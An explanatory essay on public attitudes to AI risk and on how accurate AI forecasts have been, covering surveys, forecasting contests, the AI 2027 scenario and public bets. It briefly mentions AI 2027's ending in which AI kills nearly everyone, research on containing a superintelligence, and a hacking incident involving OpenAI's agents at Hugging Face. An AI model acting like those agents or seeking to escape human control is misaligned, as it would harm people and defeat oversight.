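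Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction often don't treat it as urgent. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but didn't rank AI in their top two. Only about 2% of voters did both, which is roughly 7% of those who called extinction likely and hardly more than the 6% among voters in general.

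If the 27% of voters who called extinction from AI "likely" really expected it to kill their children, far more of them would probably put it ahead of grocery prices. Some may expect extinction only in the distant future, or think politicians can do nothing about it. Others probably ticked "likely" without thinking it through.

### Use and worry in other countries

Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found a similar division, with more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

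RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* mentions an Ipsos poll in which 63% of American adults agreed with the statement "products and services using artificial intelligence ...". People can agree with that and also be excited about AI, so widespread nervousness doesn't necessarily mean that the public rejects it.

People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more afraid of what AI will do, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). This suggests that fear of AI does not come from unfamiliarity with it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily, but more people expect AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one.

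This makes it unlikely that Americans would lose their fear simply by using chatbots more. It doesn't prove that using AI makes people afraid, though. Rich countries have more office workers whose jobs AI might take, for example, and the heaviest users within each country could still be the least worried.

### Do headlines change opinions?

News coverage of AI before ChatGPT was more favorable than many people in the industry assume. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of New York Times articles and reported in 2017 that coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although fears of losing control of AI had grown in the later years.

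Companies also strongly influenced which stories appeared. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford found that nearly 60% of 760 articles from British news outlets in 2018 were about an industry product, announcement or initiative. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. This supports part of Vinsel's argument, because a journalist who hears about a product mainly from its maker may repeat the maker's claims about what it can do, even in a critical article.

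A study of articles can't show what readers came to believe. Worry about AI also hasn't simply grown with the number of warnings. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while prominent researchers and executives were openly warning of extinction, then returned to 39% in 2026.

Experiments are better at isolating the effect of a message. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in the United States and Britain with about 10,800 people in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described harms it was already causing, or emphasized its benefits. The researchers then measured participants' concern about various dangers.

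The extinction headlines made people more concerned about catastrophes without reducing their concern about present harms. People were still more worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction. The study had enough participants that a large drop in concern about present harms would almost certainly have shown up.

We can learn less from the experiments about repeated exposure, since reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from hearing the same warning every week for three years. None of the three messages presented AI as a race. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. An experiment could have half the participants first read that China is only three months behind, then test whether their support is lower than that of the other half.

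### Do extinction warnings distract governments?

Some critics think that fear of superintelligence diverts governments from harms that AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, reconstructs their argument:

1. Discussion of existential risk has certain effects, such as increasing hype and investment, giving technology executives more influence, and directing attention to abstract future systems.
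2. If it has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The paper challenges both premises. ChatGPT itself is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and would also explain why more people began to worry about existential risk. Even if the warnings did attract investment, more money for AI wouldn't automatically mean less attention to biased software. The paper concedes that a warning can distract from current problems if it openly plays them down and concerns only systems that don't yet exist.

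AI executives could benefit from the distraction that warnings about a hypothetical threat create. An essay in Flux asks "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggests that giving such warnings is much easier for AI companies than dealing with the harm they do now. This motive is plausible, but it doesn't make the threat any less likely.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that one worry about AI usually reinforces another. Governments are a harder case, because a ministry with a limited budget may have to choose between problems that a citizen can worry about at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the effects on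 funding, expertise and political agendas as unresolved.

There is some evidence that governments do make such a trade. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. But its new priorities also included fraud and images of child abuse, which were already hurting people, so extinction warnings can't fully explain the change.

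Other cases show progress on both kinds of harm. In 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. Four years later, with extinction warnings already common, the city settled his lawsuit and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. The European Union's AI Act both bans several present uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

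Experts don't divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to pick the three areas of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24% and disinformation with 22%. All three are partly present problems and partly future ones.

Later systems have also blurred the line between current risks and those of a future superintelligence. Flux's essay said there was "no obvious path" from today's models to an AI that could evade every attempt to contain it. The hacking incident at Hugging Face shows that some research on containing a future superintelligence would also be useful against current agents, though it was far from an escape from all human control and doesn't show that OpenAI's agents were hostile. The incident reports required by California's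 SB 53 also help people who worry about either kind of risk.

When the two concerns compete for money, the better policy depends on how likely each harm is and how much a given sum would reduce it. A national government can afford both, but a city that has to choose between auditing its welfare software and funding research on superintelligence should probably do the audit, because it runs the software and can fix it.

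### Worry and expectation

People can fear AI and still expect little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and members of the public between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the public expected slower progress than the experts did and was more pessimistic about its effects.

| Question | Public | Experts |
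|---|---|---|
| When will AI succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more? (median) | 2037 | 2030 |
| How important will AI be by 2040, on a ten-point scale? (average) | 7.25 | 8.06 |
| Will AI's effect on the US over 20 years be positive? (share saying yes) | 42% | 57.5% |
| Will AI make people better at solving problems? (share saying yes) | 49% | 73% |

On the ten-point scale, credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The typical member of the public therefore expected AI to matter somewhat more than credit cards, and the typical expert expected it to matter about as much as electricity. Many of the public respondents were engaged participants from earlier studies, so they weren't quite representative, though the institute reweighted their answers to match the population.

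They also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. Similarly, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

Earlier surveys, by contrast, found that the public expected advanced AI sooner than experts did. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that in 2018 Americans gave a 50% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person by 2026, much sooner than experts predicted. In a study by Toby Walsh from the same period, the median forecast was 2039 for non-experts and 2061 for experts.

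*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports even shorter forecasts from a 2023 survey of American adults, with medians of two years for AGI and five for superintelligence. The median for "human-level AI" was also five years, although researchers often use that phrase to mean roughly the same as AGI. Many respondents evidently weren't sure what the terms meant.

The public may have become more cautious since then, but the difference between the questions probably matters more. "AGI" brings to mind films and headlines, and a respondent who can't define it may guess that it is coming soon. A question about AI finishing a day's programming work four times out of five is more likely to remind her of a chatbot's recent mistake.

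### Too high and too low at once

The same person can overestimate AI at one task and underestimate it at another. Suppose a woman asked the free version of ChatGPT in early 2023 for five books on local history, and two of them did not exist. She decided that AI makes things up and never used it again. In November 2026 she reads that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and concludes that a system this capable could run her company's payroll unattended.

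She probably expects too little of AI when it recommends books and too much when it runs payroll. A current agent can search a library catalogue and check that each book exists before recommending it. Payroll requires getting thousands of small steps right, and agents are still too unreliable for that. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent handles 95% of book searches correctly but completes only 40% of monthly payrolls without an error. If she sums up AI as "right about 70% of the time", her estimate is 25 points too low for books and 30 points too high for payroll.

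Many people have little recent experience with AI to correct such impressions. In a November 2025 poll of 1,090 adults, 38% said they never used AI for personal activities, down from 51% in April (NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026)). Others use only free versions and may judge all AI by them, though these are often weaker than the best paid ones.

Regular users can make the opposite mistake. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that people may give a system more authority than it deserves when it seems human. A chatbot can be just as fluent about a wrong drug dose as about a right one, so its fluency is almost no help to a patient deciding whether to trust it.

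Pollsters could measure these errors by asking people how often a current system would succeed at particular tasks, such as a freelance animation job, a school mathematics problem or a month of bookkeeping, and comparing the answers with test results.

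## How accurate have forecasts been?

Researchers also judge forecasters by comparing their estimates with results, and AI has a long record of predictions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, which was far too bold. Since ChatGPT appeared, many forecasts have been too cautious.

### Two forecasting contests

The fairest evidence comes from contests in which many people answer the same questions in advance, because nobody can pick out the embarrassing answers afterwards. A 2022 tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts on subjects such as AI and others "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

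AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on three benchmarks covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

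If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the same improvement in language models led to all four, so they were closer to one big surprise. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Overall, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

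Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a later survey, in which 421 people predicted AI progress by the end of 2025. Most found the survey on X or through a newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were fairly accurate. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated performance at fixing real software problems (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it in cybersecurity competitions (62% forecast, 82% actual).

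Forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Even those who expected AI to soon transform the world underestimated how much customers would pay for it within a year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

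### Predictions from both camps

Skeptics have often predicted that progress was about to stall. *Will scaling work* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate between an imaginary believer and skeptic. The skeptic expected developers to run out of high-quality text in 2024, and noted that GPT-4 solved only 1.7% of the software problems in the SWE-bench benchmark. The believer expected models to learn from their own successful attempts instead. Reasoning models soon did that, and by the end of 2025 the best score on a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench was 80.9%. The skeptic was right that adding more text wouldn't be enough, but had wrongly ruled out other methods. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040.

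Experts were also cautious about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* puts the experts' figure for 2030 at 20%. AI helped to solve two of these problems in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out two months after OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

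The table lists predictions that were specific enough to check. It is a selection, so the number of errors on each side means nothing.

| Date | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher: AI will beat radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021 | Too bold |
| March 2022 | Gary Marcus: deep learning "is hitting a wall" | ChatGPT came out eight months later, and reasoning models in 2024 | Too cautious |
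| 2022 | Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-medal level in July 2025 | Too cautious |
| March 2023 | Siqi Chen, entrepreneur: OpenAI expects GPT-5 to be AGI and to finish training that December | GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Altman said it lacked continual learning | Too bold |
| December 2023 | Patel's imaginary skeptic: text will run out in 2024, and nothing may replace it | Training on checkable problems kept progress going | Too cautious |
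| April 2024 | Elon Musk: AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | No such system by April 2026 | Too bold |
| November 2024 | Terence Tao, mathematician: FrontierMath will resist AI for "several years at least" | From 2% to 40.7% by the end of 2025 | Too cautious |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Not across the industry; over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 | Too bold |
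| 2025 | Expert panel: 20% chance of AI help with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | Two solved in 2026 | Too cautious |
| 2025 | Nate Silver, statistician: AI will match top forecasters in 10–15 years | Probably matched them on one benchmark by July 2026 | Probably too cautious |
| 2025 | Tyler Cowen, economist: the same, in 1–2 years | The same | About right so far |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Marcus was writing about reliability as well as progress, and language models still make things up. Amodei's prediction looked wrong in late 2025, but a year later Infobae reported, citing a securities filing, that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. He was wrong about the date but may have been right about where programming was heading.

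Silver and Cowen disagreed about AI on a podcast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI predicts future events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says the results are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them. But *FutureEval Spring results* describes a 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which ten professionals still beat the best bots, so Cowen hasn't clearly won the argument yet.

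François Chollet has also revised his expectations. In June 2024 he said OpenAI had probably set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because language models had drawn attention away from other research. That December, after OpenAI's o3 did well on his first set of puzzles, he called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" in ability. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency surprised his foundation again in September 2026.

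### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of about 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected the questions from nearly a thousand specialists and kept only those that leading models failed. In early 2025 the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%.

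Long Phan and colleagues, who introduced the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, wrote that models could plausibly score above 50% on it by the end of 2025. That forecast was about right. In July 2025, xAI reported that its model, using tools, scored just over 50% on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues also warned that a high score alone wouldn't show AGI, because every question on the test has a definite answer and research questions often don't.

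Part of the increase is less impressive than it looks. The test's makers removed every question that a model could answer, which guaranteed low scores at the start, and Fable 5.2 could use tools, while the models behind the 8% figure could not. Some of the test's official answers were also wrong. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The makers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. The improvement is therefore real, although the exact size of the increase isn't very meaningful.

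### What surveys of researchers asked

The best-known survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption. A year earlier, the date in a similar survey had been 2060.

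Grace and her colleagues also asked some of the researchers when every occupation would become fully automatable. The forecast was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 forecast for every task. The two dates should be almost the same, because an occupation consists of tasks. Perhaps people thought of separate problems when asked about "every task" but imagined a world without surgeons or teachers when asked about "every occupation". Either way, a researcher's answer of 2047 isn't a settled belief. Both questions also include physical work, which many definitions of AGI leave out.

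In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey with 475 respondents, in which 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about the method and didn't mention a date, although people often quote the result as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher who expected a new idea to produce AGI in 2030 could still answer "very unlikely". It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were about six months old at the time, and respondents may have disagreed about whether agents with memory would count as one.

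The expert panel that underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics gave newer forecasts in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

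The experts' 2050 date for AGI is conditional, and headlines that gave only the date would omit the condition. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20% chance by 2039. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from many people. The question also includes the time a skeptical panel would take to agree, which could be years, judging by the arguments about Astra.

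### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a research group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027. Its AI then speeds up research so much that superintelligence arrives within the year. The story has two endings, one in which the AI kills nearly everyone and another in which the developers slow down and keep control.

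The year in the title of *AI 2027* was roughly its authors' single most likely date for AGI, not their median, the date by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian and other outlets compared the old most likely year with new medians, which exaggerated how much the forecasts had changed. The complaint is fair, though naming a single year in the title made the mistake easy to make. Kokotajlo's median had also been 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025.

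The table shows the dates by which two of the authors thought AGI had a 50% chance of having arrived. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates are approximate because the group reported only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
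| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's date moved 29 years earlier in the four years before the scenario appeared, far more than it has moved since. In 2025 both men moved their dates later, partly because progress was slower than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why they then moved their dates earlier again. METR's time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of what automating programming would require.

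AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed predicted in the group's own story. The story had AI reaching 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the story, OpenBrain led its American rivals by three to nine months, but the real leader was at most about two months ahead. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75% rather than 65%.

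By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the speed at 70–90% and had moved its dates slightly earlier again. It admitted that the chapter on mid-2026 was "more of a miss". In that chapter China's government merges the country's AI projects, which hasn't happened.

The August update also introduced a simple way to estimate when AI companies would rather lose their human programmers than their AI. It starts from uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI, and assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

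months left = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date in spring 2028. If the current uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in April, it would take 13 months. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it would take 44 months. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today therefore moves the date by two and a half years.

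Kokotajlo became more confident because methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the numbers for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have favored values that fit their existing views. The forecasts also now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so if governments slow it down, a later arrival of AGI won't show that the forecasts were wrong.

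### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
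5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

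Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses if AI succeeds, and Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses if it fails. At these odds, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he thinks AI has more than about a 91% chance of succeeding (20 ÷ 22). Both men have less at stake than these amounts, because they promised to donate their money whoever wins and the bet only decides who picks the charities.

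The bet is still open, with almost thirteen months left. In September 2026 Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the tasks, but a panel of judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if they think it is feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

An AI that did the first six tasks would still need to do two of the last four. Turning proofs into checkable form looks the most achievable, since AI now writes long proofs in Lean. But the terms require it to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and checking an existing paper is a different job from writing a new proof. The work on the Riemann hypothesis might have met the standard for a discovery if Levent Alpöge had not steered it. If nothing else meets that standard, Brundage will need judges to decide that a book or screenplay deserves a major prize,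 which is partly a matter of taste.

Whether a forecast about video games has come true can depend on its wording. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play *Pokémon* or a similarly hard game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Fable 5 has finished a *Pokémon* game using only screenshots, but the bet requires an AI to learn the basics of almost any new game quickly.

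### How much confidence is reasonable?

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, but it gave no probability, so nobody can score its forecast this way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance at about 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, the penalty for that forecast is 0.0036, compared with 0.81 for a forecast of 90%.

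Checking whether 6% was the right probability takes a long record of forecasts rather than one outcome, since about six in every hundred such events should happen. The records so far support modest confidence about dates. Extending current trends is a reasonable way to predict next year's benchmark scores, but it is much less reliable for AGI, where people disagree about what would count. A forecaster who names a single year for AGI with 90% confidence is almost certainly overconfident.

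A forecast's exact terms matter as much as its probability. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) chose revenue as the test. Remmelt wins if at least two of three revenue figures fall below agreed limits by the end of 2026. The limits include $8.5 billion a quarter for Nvidia's data-center business and $400 million a year for Anthropic. AI shares fell sharply that autumn, which some newspaper readers would call a crash. But Remmelt is almost certain to lose, because Nvidia's data-center revenue was over $100 billion in the quarter the company reported in November, according to Xinhua, and Fortune reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter.

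Selected examples can make either camp look foolish. Simon, Hinton and Musk all predicted advances that did not arrive on time, and sceptics were wrong too, as with Marcus's wall, Tao's benchmark and the superforecasters' 2.3%. Successful forecasts also tend to attract less attention. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting the years to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as close to "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". A fair assessment would collect all of a person's dated predictions before checking any of them. That is often impossible because, according to FutureSearch, most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and those who do rarely update them.

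Even a good short-term record may not carry over to long-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risk of human extinction. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
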